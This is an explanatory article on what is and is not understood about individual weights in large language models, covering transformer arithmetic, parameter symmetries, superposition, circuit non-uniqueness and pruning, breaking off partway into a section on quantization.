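# What is and is not understood about the individual weights of large neural networks

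## A language model as repeated matrix multiplication

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People write only a small part of the program by hand, which specifies the order of the calculations. The rest is numbers, from millions in a small model to trillions in the largest, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the predictions are good. Most of these numbers are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices, and each number in a matrix is called a weight. Published model sizes usually count "parameters", which also include the learned numbers outside the matrices.

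Anyone who has a model's files can read the exact value of every weight, but for most weights in most models, nobody can say what the weight contributes to the model's behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young field, work backwards from the trained weights to the procedure those weights implement. Following the calculation once from beginning to end makes it easier to judge how difficult this is.

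### The path of one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small transformer on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. It has four layers, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The example in this section follows the last token of the text "The keys to the cabinet" through this model, assuming for simplicity that every word is one token. A good prediction of the next token gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys".

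The program first looks up the row for "cabinet" in the embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at that position to which every layer adds its output. So far the vector depends only on the word "cabinet", not on the plural noun three words earlier.

Before each further step the program rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, because the sums in the residual stream would otherwise drift as the layers add to them. The small model uses a method called RMSNorm, which divides each number by the root mean square of all 768:

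x̂ = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x₇₆₈²) / 768)

Usually a learned gain then multiplies each of the results.

Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. The small model has six attention heads per layer, which work side by side. Let X be the table whose rows are the rescaled vectors of all tokens in the text. Each head has four matrices of its own (query, key, value and output) and computes

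head(X) = softmax( (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ / √128 ) · X W_V · W_O

The query matrix W_Q turns the vector at "cabinet" into a query of 128 numbers, and the key matrix W_K turns the vector at every position into a key of the same length. The inner product of the query with a key is a score for that pair of positions. Dividing by √128 keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function then converts them into positive shares that add up to 1:

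softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (The literature often calls these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, which the program computes afresh for every text.) The value matrix W_V turns each position's vector into a vector of 128 numbers, the head averages these vectors across positions according to the shares, and the output matrix W_O converts the average back to 768 numbers. The program also excludes tokens that come later in the text, and it rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that a score can depend on the distance between two tokens.

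In the example, a head could give a large share to "keys" and so carry the information that the subject is plural to the position of "cabinet". The program adds the outputs of all six heads to the residual stream at that position.

The MLP layer follows. It treats every position separately and consists of a matrix, a nonlinearity and a second matrix:

x ← x + W_out · GELU(W_in · x̂)

The matrix W_in has 3,072 rows, one for each neuron. A neuron multiplies the 768 numbers of x̂ by its 768 incoming weights and sums the products. The sum passes through GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. For example, GELU(3) is 2.996 and GELU(−3) is −0.004. The neuron then multiplies the result by each of its 768 outgoing weights and adds the products to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has 1,536 weights.

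After four rounds of attention and MLP, the residual stream at "cabinet" is the sum of nine vectors: the original embedding, four attention outputs and four MLP outputs. The program rescales this sum once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The small model reuses its embedding matrix for this. The result is 50,277 scores, which a final softmax turns into probabilities. To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation for the new position.

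### Why the nonlinear steps matter

Without GELU, an MLP layer would multiply its input by W_in and then by W_out. Multiplying by two matrices gives the same result as multiplying once by their product, so a single 768 × 768 matrix could replace the layer's 3,072 neurons. The same holds for any number of successive matrices.

A network with two neurons is enough to show what a nonlinearity adds. It uses ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others unchanged:

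y = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this network computes "exclusive or", meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | first neuron: ReLU(a+b) | second neuron: ReLU(a+b−1) | output y | output without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without ReLU, the formula becomes a + b − 2(a + b − 1) = 2 − a − b, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the formula would still have the form pa + qb + c. For any function of that form, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). For exclusive or, the first sum must be 0 and the second must be 2.

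The table also shows the effect of the nonlinearity. The second neuron is at zero for three of the four inputs, so its outgoing weight of −2 affects the output only for (1,1). Because the input determines which weights affect the output, a network can apply different rules to different inputs. Attention has a similar property, since the shares that softmax produces depend on the text.

### How many weights there are

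The three-number slices of the exclusive-or network fit on a line. For the small language model the count is as follows. The six heads of a layer, at 128 numbers each, together fill the full width of 768, so that attention has four matrices of 768 × 768 weights. The MLP has two of 768 × 3,072. One layer thus holds

4 × 768² + 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 + 4,718,592 = 7,077,888 weights

and four layers hold about 28.3 million in 24 matrices. Two thirds of these are in the MLPs. The embedding matrix contributes another 38.6 million (50,277 × 768), which brings the total to the 67 million parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues report.

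This is tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, which is about 42,000 times as many.

| | Small model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 93 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads per layer | 6 | 96 |
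| MLPs per layer | 1 | 896 selectable and 2 permanent (in 92 layers) |
| Vocabulary | 50,277 | about 160,000 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Parameters | 67 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters in use for one token | 67 million | 104 billion |

K3 is a "mixture of experts", in which nearly every layer has 896 small MLPs, called experts, in place of one MLP. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes the steps. A matrix called the router computes one score per expert from the token's vector. The program picks the 16 experts with the highest scores, after a correction specific to each expert, and adds their outputs in proportion to the scores. Two more experts process every token. Each of the 896 selectable experts takes in 3,584 numbers and has 3,072 hidden units and three matrices, so it has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, weights. That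 is more than all 24 matrices of the small model combined. K3 has over 82,000 such experts, which contain about 2.7 trillion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

K3's nonlinearity is also more elaborate than ReLU. Two of an expert's matrices produce a pair of numbers g and u for each hidden unit, and the unit's activation is

[4·tanh(g/4)·σ(g)] · [25·tanh(u/25)], where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first bracket acts as a gate. It is close to zero when g is strongly negative, rises with g and levels off at 4. The second follows u and levels off at 25 in either direction. Still, like the small model, this one consists of matrices of fixed numbers with short formulas between them, and the formulas all fit on a page.

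### How training sets the weights

Nobody chooses the 28 million values. Training starts from random ones, at which point the predictions are worthless, and improves them by a procedure called gradient descent. This requires a single number for how bad the predictions are, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N predictions it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token that came next)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. If the model gave it a probability of 1, the penalty is zero. At 0.5 it is 0.69 and at 0.01 it is 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The small model, after training, reached 2.71 on text held back for testing.

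Gradient descent then works out for each weight w how the loss would respond to a small increase in w, i.e. the derivative ∂L/∂w, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the derivatives for all weights in one backward sweep through the network. The program repeats the step many thousands of times, each time with a new batch of text.

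The exclusive-or network also shows how training sets a weight. Suppose everything is in place except the second neuron's outgoing weight, v, which should be −2. For the input (1,1) the output is 2 + v where it should be 0. With the squared error (2 + v)² as the loss, the derivative is 2(2 + v). Starting from v = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −0.4, then to −0.72, then to −0.976, and after twenty steps it is within 0.03 of −2. The other three inputs do not affect v because the second neuron outputs 0 for them. The weight comes to cancel the excess in the output because each step reduces the error, without anyone specifying that role. In a language model, all weights move at once and each derivative depends on the current values of all the others, so the reasons for a weight's final value are spread over the whole history of training.

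Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, said in a 2025 O'Reilly podcast that models are "almost grown", because their makers only show them tasks and let them improve. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but in almost all cases neither understand nor need to understand the mechanisms it produces.

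### Measuring a change

Researchers have learned most of what they know about weights by altering a model and recording what changes. They usually do this by ablation, which means setting a weight or a component to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. Ameisen describes the method as guessing what a part of the model does, turning that part off, and checking whether the model stops doing it. Researchers can also ablate a component partially, for instance by halving it.

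One way to express the damage is the rise in cross-entropy loss, L. Another is perplexity, exp(L), which is the same quantity on a different scale. The small model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

Both figures look only at the token that came next, and this can hide a change. Suppose that a model gives "are" a probability of 0.5, "were" 0.4 and "is" 0.1, and that after some ablation the values for "were" and "is" have traded places. If "are" is the token that follows, the loss is 0.69 before and after. The KL divergence compares the full sets of probabilities, P before and Q after:

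D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

It is 0.42 in the example, and zero only if nothing has changed. Bushnaq and colleagues use it to check whether their model still behaves as before when they remove parts of its matrices.

### Grown, opaque, or already legible

Around 2011, before today's language models existed, the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that a human cannot understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting their values individually, in a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. He thought one could still learn much from where a model succeeds and fails.

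The best-known statements come from Sam Bowman, then at New York University and Anthropic. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), he wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model uses to produce an output. He argued that a model has hundreds of billions of connections, some of which are used many times in a single text, so any precise explanation would be too complex for a human to understand. That June, in the podcast episode *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), he added that researchers do know what happens in a literal sense. They can say that this word makes this number bigger, which makes that number smaller, "and you could keep saying that for twenty years".

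Twenty years is a fair estimate, if anything a low one. At one multiplication per second, multiplying by the small model's weights alone would take a person about two years for a single token, and the same work for Kimi K3 would take about 3,300 years. Someone who read the finished list would still not know why the model produced "are".

Bowman was describing the tools of 2023, which have since improved. Later assessments are more specific but not much more optimistic. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compared the work to gardening, since one can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without any idea how the plant works. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that earlier research had found a good deal of structure in the activations of networks, but that there had been "little progress" on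 how the parameters and nonlinearities compute with them. They were introducing a method meant to fill this gap, so they had some reason to stress it. But *Understanding Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper from July 2026 that offers no such method, similarly concludes that existing explanations are partial and cover only processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make the models interesting.

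Not everyone accepts this picture. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that deep learning is a "white box" because its arithmetic is visible, and that it seems mysterious only when people try to force the results into familiar concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are legible to anyone with good tools, and that the field had misread its own early evidence to the contrary. He calls this a working hypothesis. Several of the researchers who had reported "little progress" six months earlier also work at Goodfire. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee they have the complete picture.

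### Arithmetic, occasion and purpose

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions about a weight as one: what it does arithmetically, when it matters, and what it is for. All three have clear answers for the weight of −2 in the exclusive-or network.

A weight of −2 on the second neuron multiplies that neuron's activation by −2 and adds the product to the output. Every weight in every model does something similar, and the operation can be read in the program for all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3. In this sense, the white-box view is correct. In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, describes a "glass box", in which all the weights are visible but their meaning is not yet known.

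The −2 weight matters only for the input (1,1). In a larger network, a weight may matter for a long list of inputs, which experiments can sample. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways in which weights can have no effect for a given input. The activations may have no component in the direction to which those weights respond, so the products sum to zero, or the nonlinearity may switch a neuron off. (With GELU, a neuron's output is rarely exactly zero, so the effect is very small rather than absent.) In K3, experts that the router doesn't select for a token also contribute nothing to that token. Findings about which weights matter depend on the inputs tested. For example, someone who ablated the −2 and tested only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) would conclude that the weight was useless.

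The weight's purpose is to cancel the excess that the first neuron produces when both inputs are 1. A weight of −2 could serve many other purposes in other networks, so explaining its purpose here also requires the other five weights, the ReLU steps, the constant −1 and the knowledge that the task is exclusive or. If the −2 is ablated by setting it to zero, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the network adds its inputs. This experiment shows which input gives the wrong output, but explaining why requires an account of the whole network.

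Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. A reader of the table above meets this demanding standard for the exclusive-or network, but a language model comes without a statement of the task that any one neuron performs. Different settings of the weights can also produce the same function, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so it is not obvious which weights belong together in one explanation.

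## What the mathematics says about a single weight

In the exclusive-or network, the weight of −2 cancels an excess. The weight doesn't have to equal −2 or belong to the second neuron to do this.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Someone who lists the two neurons in the opposite order obtains

y = −2·ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a + b)

which is the same sum. In the network's file the −2 now stands where the 1 used to be, and no input could reveal the swap. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a change of this kind a symmetry, meaning a reversible change to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input.

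A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings. For the 3,072 neurons in one layer of the small language model, this number has 9,382 digits. A neuron's position in the file therefore carries no information, and neuron 17 from one training run has no particular relation to neuron 17 from another. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a paper on representing network weights, a plain stack of such layers with generic weights has no other universal symmetries, apart from those that a particular nonlinearity adds.

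ReLU adds one. If the second neuron's incoming weights and its constant are twice as large and its outgoing weight is half as large, the network becomes

y = ReLU(a + b) − 1·ReLU(2a + 2b − 2)

For the input (1,1), the second neuron now outputs 2 instead of 1, and multiplying by −1 gives the same −2 as before. Any positive factor α works, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). The outgoing weight could therefore be −0.001 or −500, but not zero or positive. The function does fix the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, here 1 × (−2).

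GELU does not have this property. Twice GELU(1) is 1.68, whereas GELU(2) is 1.95, so doubling and halving changes the output. The sizes of a GELU neuron's weights consequently mean something that the sizes of a ReLU neuron's weights do not. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists which pairs of matrices in a transformer one can rescale without any effect. The list includes the gated MLP known as SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit computes

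g·σ(g)·u

from two numbers g and u. The result is proportional to u, so one can enlarge the weights that produce u and shrink the outgoing weights by the same factor. The weights that produce g allow no such trade.

Kimi K3's variant replaces u with 25·tanh(u/25), which is not proportional to u, so the rescaling would change the unit's contribution to the output. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights that produce u and all the unit's outgoing weights leaves that contribution unchanged.

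| Nonlinearity in the MLP | Reorder the hidden units | Rescale a unit's weights | Reverse the signs of a unit's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | exact | exact | changes the output |
| GELU | exact | changes the output | changes the output |
| SwiGLU | exact | exact for the weights behind u | exact for the weights behind u |
| Kimi K3 | exact | changes the output | exact for the weights behind u |

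A positive outgoing weight in a ReLU network thus shows that the neuron raises the output, but not by how much. In K3, even the weight's sign depends on an arbitrary choice.

Networks that differ only by rescaling compute the same function, but further training can make them behave differently. Kim gives an example with two weights a and b and the loss (ab)²/2. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 have the same product. After one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the product is 0.81 in the first case and 0.585 in the second, because the derivative for each weight grows with the size of the other. Kim proves that the standard training procedures all update equivalent networks differently in this way. In an experiment with a model of 123.8 million parameters, rescaling pairs of matrices partway through training barely changed the loss at that moment but raised the final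 perplexity by 3.78.

### In attention, only products count

The query and key matrices of an attention head allow much larger changes. Let R be any invertible matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. If W_Q·R replaces W_Q and W_K·(R⁻¹)ᵀ replaces W_K, the scores become

(X·W_Q·R)(X·W_K·(R⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = X·W_Q·R·R⁻¹·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ = X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ

which is what they were before.

A very small head shows how this affects a single weight. Suppose each token is one number and queries and keys have two numbers each. Let W_Q be the row (3, 4) and W_K the row (1, 2). For two tokens with the value 1, the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Rotating both rows by the same angle can turn them into (5, 0) and (2.2, 0.4), and the score is still 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11. The weight that was 4 is now 0. Ablating it in the first version would lower the score to 3, but ablating it in the second would change nothing. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ is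 11 in both versions.

In the small language model, this product is a 768 × 768 table. For any two directions in the residual stream, it gives how strongly a token with the first attends to a token with the second. The query and key matrices of one head together contain 196,608 weights. Because R has 16,384 entries, these weights can vary in 16,384 independent ways without affecting any score.

That count ignores position. The small model uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which treats the 128 numbers in each query and key as 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position, at a different speed for each pair. R is now harmless only if applying it before these rotations has the same effect as applying it after them, which rules out any R that mixes pairs turning at different speeds. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models with fewer bits, concludes that the only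 rotations left are separate ones within each pair. One can also stretch a pair in the queries and shrink it by the same factor in the keys. With one angle and one stretch for each of the 64 pairs, 128 free numbers remain out of 16,384. RoPE also makes the product behind each score depend on the distance d between the two tokens. That product is W_Q·Θ_d·W_Kᵀ, where Θ_d is the rotation for that distance.

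The value and output matrices can still be transformed by any invertible matrix R, since RoPE does not act on them and averaging over positions is linear. Replacing W_V and W_O with W_V·R and R⁻¹·W_O leaves a head's output unchanged, so the output depends on these matrices only through their product W_V·W_O, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also points out. This freedom matters when comparing two trained models. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) first computes, for each group of heads, the rotation that brings the two models' matrices as close together as possible.

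Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw a general rule from such cases. If a quantity can change while the model's function stays the same, it is a property of the chosen parameters and not of the model. By this rule, a single entry of W_Q is a property of the chosen parameters, and so is the angle between two queries, even with RoPE.

### Why a neuron is a unit and a coordinate is not

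The same trick does not work inside an MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, so rotating back returns (1, −1) instead. Rotating the hidden layer before the ReLU and undoing the rotation afterwards therefore changes the function, while reordering the neurons and undoing that does not. This makes the individual neuron a natural unit of description. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of directions singled out in this way a privileged basis.

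The residual stream has no privileged basis. Additions and matrix multiplications work equally well in rotated coordinates, and so does RMSNorm, because its factor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that one can therefore rotate the entire residual stream without changing any prediction, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates as well. The learned gains have to move into the neighbouring matrices first. Some models use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that in these models the rotation must not change the direction in which all entries are equal. With a width of 768, that leaves 767 dimensions in which to rotate.

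An incoming weight of a neuron thus connects the neuron to one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary. A suitable rotation of these coordinates sets any one of the weights to zero without changing how the neuron responds to any text. Together, the neuron's 768 incoming weights define a direction, and no rotation changes the angle between that direction and the one in which an earlier neuron writes. The connection between two neurons in different layers can therefore be found from the inner product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector, but no single weight determines it.

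### More features than dimensions

If neurons are natural units, each might stand for one feature of the input, such as a colour in an image or a topic in a text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a privileged basis makes this arrangement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A network may benefit from representing more features than it has neurons, in which case some features have to share neurons.

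The simplest case is two features and one hidden number h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. The outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) then recover either feature when it occurs alone. If both occur at once, h is 0 and the network loses both. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list x of n features into m hidden numbers and restore it:

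h = W·x,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In the training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two hidden dimensions and no sparsity, the trained model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

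The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its directions stand at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, so if every direction has length 1, the weights are

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden number | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second hidden number | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

When only feature 1 occurs, with the value 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0) and the sums before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a constant b of −0.31 cancels the small positive ones. The output is 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the output is 1 for both and zero for the others. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the output is zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error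 "interference".

They also explain why the nonlinearity makes the difference. For a network without ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ·(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ·(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum penalizes features that the network leaves out and the second penalizes interference. If all importances are 1, keeping two features and dropping three costs 3, while the pentagon costs 7.5. With ReLU and the constant, and with one feature occurring at a time at full strength, the pentagon costs only about 0.5, since the negative interference is free and b removes the rest. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in 8% of inputs. At 99% it is one input in a thousand.

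A weight applied to a hidden number in such a layer serves several features at once. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies the first hidden number by a weight u. If training raises u by 0.1, the sum that enters the neuron's nonlinearity rises by 0.1 when feature 1 occurs and by 0.03 for features 2 and 5, and falls by 0.08 for features 3 and 4. Naming one feature therefore can't explain the purpose of u, and a change that helps with one feature disturbs the other four. If the hidden numbers were neurons, the same reasoning would make them polysemantic.

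Larger networks have much more room for this. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 768 dimensions could hold far more than 768 features with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues write of their experiments that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers dispute how far superposition accounts for the neurons of real language models.

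### One network, several explanations

Several explanations can fit the same fixed set of weights. This is a separate problem from how many sets of weights compute one function.

Exclusive or has another solution with two neurons:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Its first neuron responds to "a without b" and its second to "b without a". No reordering or rescaling turns the earlier network into this one, which uses a different method. Now let a network of four neurons compute half of each solution and add them:

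y = ½·[ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)] + ½·[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]

and let any value above ¼ count as 1. There are 16 ways to keep some of the neurons and delete the rest, and six of them give the right answer for all four inputs. The first pair is sufficient alone and so is the second. A researcher who searched for the smallest sufficient circuit would find one pair or the other and could report either "it counts the inputs and corrects for a double" or "it looks for one input without the other". Each report would omit half of what the network does.

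Méloux and colleagues carried out this kind of enumeration on small trained networks in 2025. According to Yavuz's summary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks for Boolean tasks, found significantly more equivalent circuits in wider hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. If the effect of width carries over to language models, they should have a great many equivalent circuits, but tests on Boolean functions cannot establish whether it does.

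Yavuz looked for the same effect in three language models of one to two billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, for example "Simba". Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer had been low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

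A second experiment by Yavuz used questions about capital cities and a smaller model. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values every time. They therefore acted like a constant that the rest of the network relied on, rather than a store of facts about capitals.

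One of several responses to the uniqueness problem is to require more of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by Méloux and colleagues, considers a network with two parallel pathways that are each sufficient, and shows that the ambiguity disappears if an explanation must also predict the effect of intervening on a single component. In the four-neuron network, deleting the neuron ReLU(a − b) lowers the output for (1,0) from 1 to ½, but an explanation that mentions only the first pair would predict no change.

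Another answer is that the competing circuits may be different descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. Circuits extracted with rare tokens looked different from those extracted with common tokens. Yet connections from one kind of circuit also helped with the other kind of token, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

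These results are compatible because they concern different circuits and different tests. Solutions that are interchangeable on the inputs tested may still differ on others. For example, the two exclusive-or solutions agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but at a = b = ½ the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true decomposition, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Some evidence suggests that the best level of description depends on the purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied from input to input. Accepting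 two descriptions is reasonable when both are true of the network at different levels of detail. This helps less when one of them predicts the wrong result for an intervention, as either half-explanation of the four-neuron network does.

### Whether trained networks use this freedom

Mathematically, a network can have one feature per neuron or represent five features with two numbers. Elhage and colleagues could predict which to expect because they chose the features and set their frequency and importance. Nobody has a list of these for a model trained on ordinary text. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the degree of superposition also depended on weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Two networks with the same design and data could therefore end up organized differently.

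The mathematics also allows redundant pathways without requiring them. A network can compute the exclusive-or function with two neurons or spread the same computation over four. The formulas don't determine how much of a language model is duplication of this kind, so researchers have to change the weights of trained models and measure what happens.

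## What happens when weights are deleted, rounded or rewritten

Much of the evidence about the weights of trained models comes from engineers trying to make models use less memory and run faster. They have tested how many weights they can delete, which is called pruning, and how few digits they can keep in each weight, which is called quantization.

### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest rule for choosing which weights to delete is to take those closest to zero, but a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input typically around 20, and a weight of 0.5 on an input typically around 0.2. The rule would delete the first weight, even though it contributes about 2 to the neuron's sum and the second contributes only about 0.1.

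Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, therefore gives each weight w the score

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ measures how large the weight's input is over a sample of texts (the square root of the summed squares). The method ranks the weights that feed the same output and deletes those with the lowest scores. This ranking is immune to the rescaling that ReLU allows. If someone doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, the scores of the outgoing weights stay the same, because their input has doubled. The scores of the incoming weights all double, so their order doesn't change.

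SparseGPT, also from 2023, adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. If two inputs of a neuron always have the same value and their weights are 0.3 and 0.5, the method can delete the 0.3 and raise the 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the sum. The deletion is harmless even though the deleted weight contributed to the sum.

### How much can go, and which answers change

SparseGPT removed half of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only slightly. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study with a similar result for the simpler method of deleting the smallest weights. The study found that this method can remove 30 to 50% of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining, but that performance collapses beyond a sharp threshold.

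Whether a network can do without a neuron depends on which others have already been deleted. The four-neuron network that computes exclusive or still works without either one of its two pairs of neurons, but one more deletion breaks it. Being able to delete half of the weights therefore doesn't mean that half of them do nothing.

Average scores can also hide damage. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) pruned BERT (a transformer from 2018) and a BiLSTM (an older kind of network). They used eight pruning methods and trained 30 copies for each setting, 9,840 runs in all. Most methods could remove up to half of the weights with a tolerable loss of average accuracy. For each text, they then compared the majority prediction of the 30 pruned copies with that of 30 intact ones, so that chance variation in a single run could not explain a difference.

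With one size-based method, pruned and intact BERT models disagreed about the following share of the texts:

| Share of weights deleted | Does one sentence follow from another? | Which of 54 categories fit a document? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 40% |
| 70% | 12% | 45% |
| 90% | 16% | 56% |

The figures for documents are higher partly because a difference in any one of the 54 categories counts as a disagreement. The texts that produced disagreements were generally longer and contained more difficult words. Accuracy also fell much more on these texts than on average, partly because of how Tropeano and colleagues selected them. The reason for caution about averages also applies to current language models, but the percentages do not, because these classifiers are small and most of the methods involved further training during or after pruning.

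### Rounding

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A common starting point is 16 bits per weight. With N bits, the simplest method divides the range of a group of weights into 2ᴺ evenly spaced levels and moves each weight to the nearest one. The distance between levels is

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᴺ − 1)

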